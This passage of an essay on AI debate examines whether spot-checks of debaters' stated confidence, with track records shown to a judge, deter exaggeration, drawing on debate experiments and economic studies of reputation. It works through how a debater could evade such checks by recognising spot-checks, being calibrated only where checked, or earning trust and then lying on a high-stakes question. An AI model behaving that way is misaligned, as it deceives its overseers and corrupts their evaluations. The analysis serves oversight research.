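3. The funder draws 100 findings at random and pays a laboratory to repeat them. These are the spot-checks.
4. The program compares the stored probabilities with the laboratory's results and adds the scores to a record for that exact version of each model.
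5. The judge decides the other 900 debates with each debater's record beside the transcript. The developer can also add the spot-check scores to the debaters' reward in training.

In another version, the funder already holds 100 unpublished results and shuffles them into the list at the start. The debater still has to commit before it learns any answer.

The protocol works less well when researchers assign each debater a side, as they do in most experiments. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this to guarantee that one debater argued for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. A debater with an assigned side argues for the truth half the time whatever its character, so a judge can't assess its character by how often its side was right. And if it is assigned answer B but gives B only a 30% chance of being right, it has to undercut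 its own case to be honest. These problems mostly disappear when debaters choose their own answers, as in the original 2018 design. Michael and colleagues also suggest that future debaters should generate the answers they defend.

A track record applies to only one version of a model, because further training can change how well the model's confidence matches the facts. A judge who relies on a record needs the model to stay the same while the record accumulates, but a developer who rewards good spot-check scores in training changes the model with every update. The simplest arrangement is probably to use spot-checks as a reward during training, then freeze the model and start a new record for the judge.

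When a model debates a copy of itself, both debaters have the same track record, so the judge can't use it to favor one over the other. The record is still of some use if it separates claims by confidence, because the judge can then discount claims made at the confidence levels where the model is overconfident.

### Experiments that have tried parts of it

No published experiment appears to have run the whole protocol. Several have used known answers in debates, mostly to improve the judge.

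Michael and colleagues nearly gave judges the information needed to build a track record. Their 19 participants, mostly competitive debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

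Judges in this experiment stated probabilities and were scored against the known answers with a proper scoring rule, which gave them a reason to be calibrated. Debaters had a reason to persuade, because their score depended only on the final probability the judge gave their side. Everyone learned the right answer after each debate, but the software hid participants' identities from one another until they had filled in a feedback form. A judge who had just been misled could become more careful in general, but could not tell during the next debate whether the same person was debating again.

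The judges did use checkable claims within a debate. The software highlighted genuine quotations from the story, so judges could be sure the words were in it. Although nobody had told the judges to punish lies heavily, they usually decided strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious one. Spot-checks rely on the same inference, from a claim the judge can check to one the judge can't. The inference was sometimes wrong. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, about two debates, the honest side had been caught saying something false. One exposed falsehood is weak evidence about which side is right, and a longer record would give it less weight.

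Anthropic's work went further in training the judge. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, quotes a research plan drafted by Bowman and Lanham, under which a judge would train extensively on questions with known answers while "working with a fixed population of debaters". A judge that met the same debaters repeatedly could learn whose claims tend to be right, even without a written record. But the plan doesn't mention scoring the debaters' own confidence, and the experiments had one model, based on Claude 2, debate itself instead of using a varied population.

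Each copy wrote one argument about a story the judge couldn't read, and neither saw the other's argument. Software marked which quotations were genuine. The debater earned more reward the more strongly the judge favoured its side, while the judge learned from the correct answers to a pool of 1,586 questions. On 500 questions held out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same answers but shown only the questions and the two options, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge's improvement came from reading the arguments better.

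Radhakrishnan also varied the debaters' skill, by using models from different stages of training and by having them pick their most convincing argument from several drafts. A more skilled debater on the wrong side still misled judges considerably, but the trained judge resisted notably better than the untrained one. This is encouraging for using known-answer questions to make judges harder to fool. It doesn't show that a judge can learn which debater to trust, because both debaters were the same model and exactly one was right in each debate.

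Known answers may not always be necessary. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself, rewarding it with the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the trained debaters, although their reward did not depend on the correct answers. The same training without an opponent did not produce a similar gain.

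The debaters in that experiment could quote from the story, however, so the judge had some evidence it could rely on. The case for spot-checks is strongest where debaters can't show the judge such evidence. Arnesen and colleagues also had to train the judge before it could supply a sensible reward, because the unmodified GPT-4 Turbo gave overconfident probabilities. They trained it on verdicts from earlier debate experiments, including those of Michael's human judges.

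The table compares these experiments with the work of Damani and colleagues described earlier, in which a model answered questions alone.

| Experiment | Did the speaker state its own confidence? | What the known answers were for | Did a judge see the speaker's record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | No | Scoring judges and giving them feedback | No |
| Radhakrishnan | No | Training the judge | No |
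| Arnesen and colleagues | No | Measuring the judge's accuracy | No |
| Damani and colleagues | Yes | Rewarding accuracy and calibration | There was no judge |

The missing experiment would combine the last row with one of the others and then show the judge the record. Michael and colleagues set out a research agenda that partly covers this, though here too the calibration training is for the judges. They want researchers to collect hard questions with known answers in many fields, give skilled human judges this training and continuous feedback, and use their verdicts to train an AI judge.

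### A trickle of tested claims

One alignment researcher has informally suggested a different reason to include testable claims. If a group of AI agents is rewarded only according to one another's judgments, and not the facts, the agents might settle on a consistent but distorted way of reporting what they know. In the simplest case, they could all call every true claim false and every false claim true. Their reports would be just as consistent with one another as honest ones, so a reward based on consistency would be the same for both.

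If the agents know that a small share of the claims will actually be tested, and that the results will affect their rewards, the distorted convention should stop benefiting them. The researcher has not tested this hypothesis.

Something similar could happen to confidence in a debate. If debaters say 99% whenever they are about 60% sure, a judge who is used to them might cope well enough, but a newcomer would not know what the number meant. A modest number of spot-checks would reveal it. That many checks are more plausibly enough for this purpose than for deterrence, because a shared convention affects many claims, so testing one claim gives evidence about all of them. Deterrence depends on how likely a debater thinks it is that a particular question will be checked, and on the size of the penalty if it is.

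### How heavy the penalty has to be

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The debater that is right 70% of the time is deciding whether to state 70% or 99% confidence. It gets 1 point for winning an unchecked debate and 0 for losing, and saying 99% raises its chance of winning by 0.2. One question in ten is a spot-check, where the debater gets nothing for winning and loses points equal to its Brier score multiplied by a weight, *w*.

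Exaggeration gains the debater 0.2 points on nine questions out of ten, or 0.18 points per question on average. On the tenth, it raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.294, an increase of 0.084. The gain and the cost are equal when

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × *w* × 0.084

which gives a *w* of about 21. The Brier penalty therefore has to count about 21 times as much as a win before the debater does better by saying 70% than by saying 99%. If the developer simply added an unweighted Brier score to the reward, exaggeration would gain 0.18 points per question and cost less than 0.01.

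More generally, if *s* is the share of questions that are spot-checks, *g* is the gain in the chance of winning, *p* is the true rate of being right and *q* is the exaggerated figure, deterrence requires

*w* > *g*(1 − *s*) / [*s*(*q* − *p*)²]

Checking more questions reduces the necessary weight quickly.

| Share of questions that are spot-checks | Weight needed to deter a jump from 70% to 99% |
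|---|---|
| 1% | 235 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 21 |
| 25% | 7 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

A smaller gain from exaggerating also lowers the required weight proportionally. Assertive wording moved the AI judges in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by less than 0.2, so assuming a gain of 0.2 may be too pessimistic for some judges. However, a debater trained to win might find more effective ways to sound sure. With a gain of 0.1 and one check in ten questions, the weight would be about 11. A judge who sees the record and discounts inflated claims would also reduce the gain.

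A weight of 21 is still not enough to make the debater honest, because it can state a confidence between 70% and 99%. Suppose each extra percentage point of stated confidence improves its chance of winning by the same amount, for a total gain of 0.2 at 99%. The Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is very small for the first few points. Going from 70% to 71% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0001 and the chance of winning by about 0.007. At a weight of 21, the debater would do best by saying about 85%. Limiting the exaggeration to 5 points would require a weight of about 62, and under these assumptions no finite weight would eliminate it.

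Heavy weights make the debater's reward depend more on luck. At a weight of 21, a debater that honestly claims 70% confidence and turns out to be wrong loses as much reward as it would gain from ten wins. Honesty still has a higher expected reward than jumping to 99%, but training uses individual rewards and needs many debates to average out the luck. A large penalty on a small share of questions also gives the debater a strong incentive to work out which questions those are.

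### Gold questions and why spot-checks must look ordinary

In paid crowdsourcing, employers have long faced a similar problem, because they give many people small tasks, such as labelling pictures, and can't afford to verify every answer. They often include a few "gold questions", whose answers they already know, and judge each worker by the results. Studies of expert judgment use similar "seed questions". Gold questions usually measure whether workers are accurate and paying attention, while a spot-check measures whether a debater's confidence is justified. Both depend on the person or model treating the known questions like the rest.

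Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers can cooperate to identify disguised gold questions. Their system used a browser plug-in and a server to pool what workers had seen. Because a requester has a limited stock of gold questions, the system could use the pooled data to infer which tasks were likely to be gold. Checco and colleagues tested it with real data from a popular crowdsourcing platform.

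Checco and colleagues found that workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the questions flagged as gold but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work went up.

That result offers only limited reassurance about AI debaters. The workers had little reason to do the other tasks badly except to save effort, whereas a debater can gain by exaggerating on every question it believes to be a target. AI debaters also don't need a plug-in to pool what they know. Copies of a model share their training, so if one copy earns a better reward by recognising a recurring spot-check, the resulting update changes all of them.

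The calculation above assumed that the debater couldn't tell spot-checks from target questions. If it recognises half the spot-checks and is honest on those, while exaggerating everywhere else, the penalty falls on only half as many questions, so the weight has to double to about 43. If it recognises nine in ten, the weight has to rise to about 214. If it recognises all of them, no weight is large enough, because the debater can have an excellent record by being perfectly calibrated on every spot-check, and still say 99% on every target question.

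So spot-checks must look like target questions to the debater. The match can be imperfect, because the debater responds to the probability, given everything it can see, that the question is a spot-check. If a target question looks only 2% likely to be a check, the debater will behave as if only 2% of all questions were checks, and the weight needed to stop the jump to 99% is about 117. Every target question must therefore resemble enough spot-checks to keep that probability reasonably high. Current AI models can often tell a test from real use.

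Topic, difficulty, length and wording could all reveal that a question is a spot-check. School-style questions with tidy answers would be a poor choice if the target questions are messy research problems. Reusing a small stock of questions would also be risky, for the same reason that gold questions are. In Radhakrishnan's experiments, the judge that saw no arguments memorised the correct answers to its training questions without getting better at new ones. A debater that memorised the spot-checks would similarly earn a record that reflected its memory.

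Published answers create the same difficulty before the first debate. Michael and colleagues warn that GPT-4 had probably seen their science fiction stories in its training data, since they came from a public collection. This did no harm there, because the debaters were supposed to know the story. But a debater that has already read the answers to the spot-checks can get them all right with high confidence, and its record will then make its confidence look more reliable than it is on questions where it has to reason under uncertainty.

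The funder in the opening example avoids most of these problems by drawing the spot-checks after the debaters have stated their confidence. Until the draw, each of the 1,000 findings has the same one-in-ten chance of being checked, so a debater can't recognise which ones will be. Questions about the future could work in a similar way if the answers arrive in time to be useful. Researchers have sketched a design, not yet run with language models, in which AI systems argue about whether planned experiments will succeed and receive their rewards after someone carries the experiments out.

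Random spot-checks discourage exaggeration only on questions that could be selected for checking. The funder could have repeated any of the 1,000 experiments but lacked the money to repeat them all. Other target questions have answers that nobody can establish, or can establish only years after the decision that depends on them. These questions can't be used as spot-checks, so a debater that can identify them can exaggerate about them without risking the penalty.

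## The objection that a debater can build trust and then exploit it

A good record on spot-checks shows how a debater behaved while earning it. Economists have long studied advisors who could gain more from a lie than their good reputation is worth. In their models, reputation alone doesn't secure honesty, even when everyone eventually learns the truth, and it can make honest advisors less candid. The models assume that the advisor plans ahead to serve fixed interests, which may not be true of a trained debater.

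### Saving the lie for the question that matters most

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an advisor without knowing if the advisor shares their interests or opposes them. An opposed advisor who lied at every opportunity would soon lose the person's trust, so it builds credibility by giving accurate and valuable information for a while. It exploits that trust by lying once it would gain more from a lie than from staying trusted.

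Suppose a dishonest debater gains only by misleading the judge. A successful lie earns 5 points on the fifth question and 1 point on any other. The judge believes the debater at first, but learns the truth after every question and ignores the debater once it has lied, so the debater can lie successfully only once. The debater's discount factor is 0.9, so a point on the next question is worth 0.9 points now. At the first question, waiting to lie on the fifth is worth 5 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.28 points, compared with 1 point for lying immediately.

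| Question | Gain from lying now | Value of staying trusted | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.28 | Truth |
| 2 | 1 | 3.65 | Truth |
| 3 | 1 | 4.05 | Truth |
| 4 | 1 | 4.50 | Truth |
| 5 | 5 | 0.90 | Lie |

With a discount factor below about 0.67, the debater would lie on the first question, and the judge would be rid of it with little harm done. A more patient debater is honest for longer and does more harm. Its first four answers look exactly like an honest debater's, so no analysis of the record at that point could tell the two debaters apart.

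A judge who understood all this would be wary of the fifth question, so saving the lie for it would be less attractive. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, calculated how these considerations should balance and tested the prediction on students in Paris. Advisors sent 20 messages, each true or false, to a receiver who learned after each one whether it had been true. The fifth message counted five times as much as any other. One advisor in five was a computer program that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the truth.

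If everyone had reasoned perfectly, about 14% of the human advisors would have told the truth four times and lied on the fifth message. In fact 28% did, and they averaged 361 points over the first five messages, against 292 for advisors who lied sooner. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% became steadily more trusting through the fifth, and only 24% became more trusting at first and then turned cautious by the fifth. Receivers almost completely stopped relying on an advisor after seeing one lie, but by then the damaging lie had usually worked.

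The software made each human advisor send about ten false messages in total, so the experiment shows how people time their lies but gives little evidence of how many would choose to lie. Receivers also did better in a version that told them how the advisors earned money. In the first two rounds of that version, advisors still gained by saving the lie, but afterwards this had no clear advantage. A judge who knows what a debater stands to gain, and has been fooled before, may learn when to be careful.

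AI debate is worse than these models in one respect, because a lie on a target question is never discovered. Sobel's advisor loses its reputation when it lies, since the lie is found out, but the debater keeps both the 5 points and the judge's trust, and can lie again on the next target question. Even a lie that is discovered may barely affect the debater's record. If 99 of its 100 claims at 99% confidence were true, it is perfectly calibrated, though the false claim could have been the only one that mattered.

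### When guarding a reputation pays

Reputation can still discourage advisors from exploiting trust. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment with 690 people in which most advisors gave up some profitable advice to stay credible. Each group had one advisor and five investors. In every round, an investor could keep 7 units of money or invest, and an investment returned the number of people who invested plus a quality score from 0 to 5. The advisor received a private signal of the quality, usually correct 80% of the time, and recommended investing or not.

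The advisor earned 10 units if everyone invested and 2 otherwise, except at quality 0, when it earned 10 only if nobody invested. At quality 1, full investment therefore paid the advisor 10 units but left each investor with 6 instead of 7. An advisor thinking only of the current round would recommend investing on any signal of 1 or more.

Only 12 of the 84 advisors in the four main versions consistently did so during their first 20 rounds. Another 24 recommended investing only on a signal of 2 or more, 20 were more cautious, and the remaining 28 followed no rule closely enough to classify. In groups that had been investing little before the advice began, advisors who followed the 2-or-more rule were more than twice as likely as the others to earn above the median. Cooper and colleagues also had a program follow the self-serving rule. Investors followed its advice 67% of the time, compared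 with 80% for human advisors in the standard version, and the program earned no more than those advisors did.

The advisors then moved to new groups, who saw a summary of the advisors' earlier advice and its results, which is close to what a judge with a track record would see. When advisors who had never recommended a bad investment said to invest, an average of 4.08 of the five new investors did so, compared with 3.83 for advisors with one bad recommendation and 2.92 for those with two or more. Part of this loss of trust was due to bad luck, since advisors also lost credibility when an inaccurate signal had caused their bad advice. Showing investors afterwards what signal the advisor had received would have let them excuse honest mistakes, but it did not significantly raise anyone's earnings.

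These results are encouraging, but the experiment had no single question worth far more than the rest, and the truth was always revealed. Investors also punished bad advice only briefly. They invested less the next two times the advisor recommended it, but by the third time the effect was no longer statistically clear. A debater that could win back trust that quickly would risk little by telling a well-timed lie. Some of the advisors' influence also came from investors' need to act together, not from the advisors' honesty. Investors followed recommendations just as closely in a version where they could see the signal themselves.

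### Experts who want to look well informed

An advisor can have reason to misreport even when its interests don't conflict with those of the person it advises. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants people to think its information is good. An evaluator judges the expert by comparing its report with what happened. They proved that even with this check, the expert almost always has a reason to shade its report when the evidence can vary by fine degrees. In their main examples, the expert shades its report toward what people already expected, because an unusual prediction looks like the product of bad information.

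Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested a simple case in an experiment. A ball has a coloured shell, which the expert sees, and a coloured core, which everyone sees later. It comes from one of two urns with equal probability. Shell and core always match in the informative urn and are unrelated in the other. Eight in ten balls in each urn have a blue core. The expert is paid according to how likely the evaluator thinks it is that the ball came from the informative urn.

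If the expert sees an orange shell, the chance of a blue core is still 4 in 7, or 57%. An evaluator who trusts the report will put the chance of the informative urn at two thirds if the reported shell matches the core, and at zero if it doesn't. Truthfully reporting orange gives the expert an average rating of 3/7 × 2/3, or 0.29. Reporting blue gives 4/7 × 2/3, or 0.38, so the expert does better by lying.

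This lie is a form of overconfidence. An expert who really had seen a blue shell would put the chance of a blue core at 92%, so the one who saw orange is in effect saying 92% when it believes 57%. A Brier score would discourage this, since the average penalty is 0.24 for saying 57% and 0.37 for saying 92%. The incentive to lie comes from rewarding the expert for seeming well informed instead of for stating the right probability. A judge who uses a debater's record to estimate how much it knows may recreate that incentive.

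If only six in ten cores are blue, the expert does better by reporting truthfully, as long as the evaluator trusts the expert. The experiment had 94 participants, and, as predicted, those playing experts were more truthful in this case. Once they had some experience, they chose to report truthfully 49% of the time with six blue cores in ten and 37% of the time with eight. Some people were honest even when it was against their interest, probably because they dislike lying, but a debater trained to win may not share that dislike.

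In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to make an expert's reputation depend strongly on whether their statements turn out to be accurate. That should help in the six-in-ten case. In the eight-in-ten case, misreporting is still advantageous even if the evaluator reacts to accuracy as strongly as the evidence allows.

The distortion can also reverse. The experts in the cases so far don't know how good they are, but Ottaviani and Sørensen also considered experts who do know, and whose evaluators expect them to state their overall beliefs honestly. Better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so in their examples every expert wants to exaggerate. A debater that knows roughly how capable it is, and has to state a probability, looks more like these experts.

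### Honest advisors who protect their name

Morris (1997) showed that even an advisor who cares only about the listener's welfare may lie. In his example, a social scientist is not racist, but her honest advice on one policy matches what racists recommend. Giving that advice would improve the current decision, but it would also make the policy maker more suspicious of her, whatever the outcome, and so less willing to listen next time. She may therefore misreport the evidence now so that the policy maker will heed better advice later.

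In Morris's main model, a good advisor tells the truth if the current decision is important enough. If the decision is unimportant enough, the advice is uninformative, because even a good advisor would rather protect its reputation. Sobel's hostile advisor, by contrast, is truthful when little is at stake. If debaters behaved like these advisors, a record built on trivial spot-checks would make honest debaters look worse than they are and dishonest ones look better, which is a reason to include some spot-checks on important decisions.

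The distortion arises when the judge expects bad advisors to push in a particular direction, because an honest advisor then avoids the answer a bad one would give. When bad advisors want the listener to be wrong but favour no particular answer, Morris found that concern for its reputation gives a good advisor a reason to tell the truth. Spot-checks should therefore avoid questions where one answer would make any debater look biased. For example, if a judge suspects AI systems of playing down the risks of AI, a debater that cares about its future influence has a reason to overstate them.

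### Rewarding "I don't know"

An honest debater sometimes has to admit that it doesn't know. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) asks what would make a policy expert who wants to look competent admit this. In its model, some questions are answerable and others are not. An unanswerable question still has an outcome that can be seen later, like that of a coin toss, but nobody can know it in advance. A competent expert learns the answer to any answerable question and recognises the rest as unanswerable. An incompetent expert never learns an answer and can't tell which questions are answerable.

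Suppose the decision maker later finds out whether the expert was right. A wrong guess shows that the expert didn't know, as admitting ignorance would have, while a lucky guess makes the expert look informed. So an expert that cares only about its reputation for competence always prefers to guess, however reliably someone checks the answers. The argument assumes that a wrong guess looks no worse than an admission. Backus and Little justify this by assuming that experts who face the same incentives act alike, so competent experts without an answer are as likely to guess as incompetent ones.

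The result changes if the decision maker also learns whether the question was answerable. A competent expert can then safely admit ignorance on an unanswerable question, because the decision maker will see that nobody could have done better. Guessing becomes dangerous, because the decision maker will recognize a confident answer to such a question as a bluff, even if it happens to be right.

The figures below illustrate this with invented numbers. Half of all experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. Each figure is the average probability that a decision maker who expects honesty will then assign to the expert being competent.

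| What the decision maker learns | Expert without an answer | Admits not knowing | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | Competent or incompetent | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| That, and whether the question was answerable | Competent | 0.50 | 0 |
| That, and whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the decision maker learns both whether the question was answerable and whether the answer was right, even an incompetent expert does better by admitting ignorance. If the decision maker learned only whether the question was answerable, competent experts would still be candid, but incompetent ones would sometimes bluff because nobody would catch their wrong answers to answerable questions.

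Spot-checks in AI debate should therefore include some questions that no debater could answer from the material it has, for example by withholding the document that contains the answer. The marker should record both the outcome and whether the evidence could have settled the question. If it couldn't, a debater that says 50% has done as well as it could, while one that says 95% has bluffed even if it is right. Saying 50% on an answerable question is honest but shows that the debater lacked knowledge it could have had.

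A Brier score already discourages bluffing on average, since lower scores are better and the expected score on a coin toss is 0.25 at 50% confidence and about 0.49 at 99%. But a debater that gets more unanswerable questions will have a worse average score than an equally good rival, and a judge who doesn't know this will mistake its honest doubt for ignorance. It is hard to decide which questions are answerable, because the people who write them know less than the debater and may call a question unanswerable when the debater has found a way to answer it. Withholding the document that contains the answer doesn't make a question unanswerable if the debater read that document during training.

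### Hidden checks, high stakes and direct training

Hiding which questions are spot-checks, as described earlier, doesn't fully answer Sobel, because it doesn't hide which questions are important. If one question matters as much as fifty ordinary ones, a debater that recognizes this may take a risk there that it wouldn't take elsewhere.

The judge can respond by checking important questions more often. Suppose that staying trusted is worth 4.5 points to the debater, as it was at the fourth question in the earlier example, and that the debater loses all of that if a lie is exposed. If the judge checks before anyone acts on the answer, an exposed lie gains nothing. A lie that would gain *G* points then benefits the debater on average only if the chance of a check is below *G*/(*G* + 4.5).

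| Gain from a successful lie | Chance of a check needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 18% |
| 5 points | 53% |
| 50 points | 92% |

The research funder described earlier could afford to repeat 100 of 1,000 experiments. It could check 55 of the 100 most important findings and 45 of the other 900. That would be just enough to deter a 5-point lie on the important findings. Each of the others would have only a 5% chance of being checked, well short of the 18% needed to deter even a 1-point lie.

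When the stakes are very high, the timing of spot-checks matters more than their frequency. If the judge checks an answer only after someone has acted on it, the debater keeps what it gained from the lie and loses only the 4.5 points of trust. A debater that gains 5 points from a lie then comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. The judge needs to either check before the decision or impose a penalty larger than the loss of trust.

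Another option is to start a new debater on minor questions and raise the stakes as its record grows. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analysed a repeated advice game in which one party controls the stakes, and found that the stakes rise over time when the possible conflict of interest is large. Starting small limits the damage from a debater that lies early, but it gives a patient debater another reason to wait until the stakes are higher.

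The reply most specific to AI is that a developer doesn't have to rely on a debater's concern for its reputation. A human advisor has fixed aims and decides whether honesty serves those aims. Training changes the debater itself, so rewarding calibrated answers on spot-checks can make it more inclined to give them, even if it never considers whether it will be trusted later. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that direct payments could also restore truthful reporting in their economic model if the report is verifiable, and a proper scoring rule in training plays a similar role.

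If training rewards each debate separately, it also gives the debater no reason to sacrifice a win now for influence later. In the earlier example, this is a discount factor of zero, and the debater would lie on the first question where lying increases its reward. This helps the judge, because early lies show up in the record. But the prospect of losing the judge's trust would not deter the debater, so the penalty on spot-checks would have to deter lying on its own. Once the developer freezes the model after training, the judge can still treat a bad record as a warning, but the model no longer learns from it.

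Direct training doesn't guarantee that a model learns to state its true confidence on every question. The rules "state your true confidence" and "state your true confidence when someone might check" produce the same answers on every spot-check, so they receive the same reward. To follow the second rule, a model only has to respond to some difference between questions people can check and questions they can't. It doesn't need a long-term plan or any interest in its reputation.

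## Whether the judge gets feedback, and at what cost

A spot-check can penalise a debater in training even if the judge never learns the result, but it can change the judge's verdicts only if the judge does. In the witness experiments, the researchers told participants every outcome, and participants turned against confident speakers who had been wrong, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. In ordinary life, people often have to work to learn whether an advisor was right, and sometimes they can't find out. That difference explains a good part of the disagreement over whether overconfidence hurts or helps the speaker.

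### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues tested both views in two experiments. In the first, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges. An advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named one range and gave a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

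Each participant had one fictional advisor. Confident advisors stated an average confidence of 95%, and hesitant ones 30%. On the first five photographs, the advisor was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. On the last five, the advice was always right, but participants got no stated confidence and no feedback. They then rated the advisor's credibility by responding to six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor".

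The second experiment had 377 participants and five photographs, and varied whether participants got feedback. The table gives the credibility ratings from the first experiment and from the 120 people in the second who got free feedback. The Brier scores are calculated from the advisors' average confidence.

| Advisor | Brier score | Credibility, first experiment | Credibility, second experiment |
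|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, always right | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Hesitant, always right | 0.49 | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Hesitant, always wrong | 0.09 | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident, always wrong | 0.90 | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confident advisors who were wrong came last both times, which supports the calibration hypothesis. But participants cared more about accuracy than calibration. The hesitant advisor who was always right has a much worse Brier score than the hesitant one who was always wrong, because it put only 30% on answers that turned out to be correct. Participants still found it far more credible, which is reasonable because they wanted to know the right weight.

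Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved their estimates toward the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). In the first experiment, participants moved 0.84 of the way toward advisors who had been right and 0.54 of the way toward those who had been wrong. The advisor's confidence made no clear difference (0.67 for confident advisors and 0.71 for hesitant ones), and among advisors who had been wrong, confident ones did not lose significantly more influence than hesitant ones. The second experiment gave the same result when feedback was free.

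Participants therefore penalised misplaced confidence when they rated the advisor, but not when they decided how far to follow the advice. The evidence of overconfidence was about as strong as five photographs could provide. A calibrated advisor who says 95% would be wrong on all five about once in three million tries, while one who says 30% would be wrong on all five about once in six. The difference between ratings and influence may be the split that Sah and colleagues expected, but they also suggest that the measure of influence may be less reliable than the ratings, in which case the study could have missed a modest penalty.

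If debate judges behave like these participants, free feedback helps the honest debater by removing the advantage of sounding sure. But it doesn't penalise exaggeration enough to deter it. The judge thinks less of a debater who exaggerates, but that debater loses no more influence than a hesitant one who makes the same errors. A developer who wants to deter exaggeration would still need to penalise it directly in the debater's reward.

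### When feedback is missing or costs a lottery ticket

Another 131 participants in the second experiment got no feedback. They rated confident advisors a little more credible than hesitant ones (3.54 against 3.20) and followed their advice much more (0.93 against 0.60). The advisor's accuracy made no difference, since participants couldn't tell whether the advisor was right.

Here, too, people's ratings were more cautious than their behavior. Participants rated the credibility of a confident advisor who was right at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, so they did not fully assume that a confident stranger was accurate. Yet they followed that advisor to about the same extent in both cases (0.89 and 0.84).

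The remaining 126 participants had to give up one lottery ticket each time they wanted feedback. They decided before each photograph, and those who requested feedback learned how far off the advisor had been after making their final estimate. A photograph could earn at most two tickets, and the feedback came too late to help with that photograph, so requesting it every time would have been a mistake. Participants requested it 22% of the time, and more than half never did.

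Participants bought feedback less often when their advisor was confident, which is more worrying than the low overall rate. Those with a confident advisor bought it only 0.63 times out of five on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with a hesitant advisor. Whether the advisor was right had no effect on how often they bought it.

| Feedback | Influence of confident advisors | Influence of hesitant advisors |
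|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One ticket, all participants | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| One ticket, participants who never bought it | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| One ticket, participants who bought it at least once | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When feedback was free, the difference in influence between confident and hesitant advisors could have been due to chance. Charging one ticket for feedback was enough to restore a clear advantage for confident advisors. That advantage came from people who never bought feedback and followed confident advisors about twice as far as hesitant ones. Confidence did not sway the people who bought feedback, but since they chose to buy it, they may have been harder to sway in the first place.

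These results help reconcile the two views but don't settle the matter. The students in Price and Stone's stock experiments also saw outcomes for free, and they still preferred the overconfident advisor. Sah and colleagues point out that the stock advisors' confidence differed by only about 15 percentage points, compared with 65 for the advisors in their own study, and the larger gap may have made the exaggeration easier to spot.

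### Why people check confident claims least

A judge who takes a debater's stated confidence at face value can have good reason not to check its most confident claims. Suppose the judge loses 10 points for a wrong verdict and can give up 1 point to look up the right answer before deciding. If the debater says it is 70% sure, the judge expects a check to prevent an error three times in ten, saving 3 points on average. If the debater says 99%, the expected saving is only 0.1 points, so the judge skips the check. But if the debater is right only 60% of the time when it says 99%, checking would have saved 4 points on average.

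Anyone who presumes that speakers are calibrated will trust an overconfident debater too much. The debater benefits because its stated confidence makes the judge both more likely to believe the claim and less likely to investigate it.

People treat AI systems much the same way. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answers to obscure questions about capital cities or look them up later. Participants saw only the opening words of each answer. They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time when those words expressed certainty, and to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the words expressed doubt.

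Participants also relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. A debater may therefore be able to avoid scrutiny by leaving out any sign of doubt, without claiming to be certain. This is another reason to require a probability with every answer.

Even people who know that chatbots make mistakes check them unevenly. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. High stakes prompted 38.9% to double-check. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking.

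Giving people more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them check more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with an AI's help and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. They answered no more accurately than people who saw no uncertainty scores, and they checked less, clicking links on about 32% of questions rather than 56% and searching the web on 25% rather than 34%.

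A single score for the whole answer did not significantly reduce checking, so the detailed display may have made people feel they had already examined the answer. A judge who sees a debater's track record could likewise scrutinise the arguments less. Villavicencio and colleagues displayed the AI's uncertainty rather than its past performance, so nobody yet knows whether a track record has this effect.

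### Conversations with an AI that was always wrong

An AI debater can argue with the judge at length, and its arguments may outweigh a poor record. The closest test of this is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on conversations with language models. Participants first answered 30 questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

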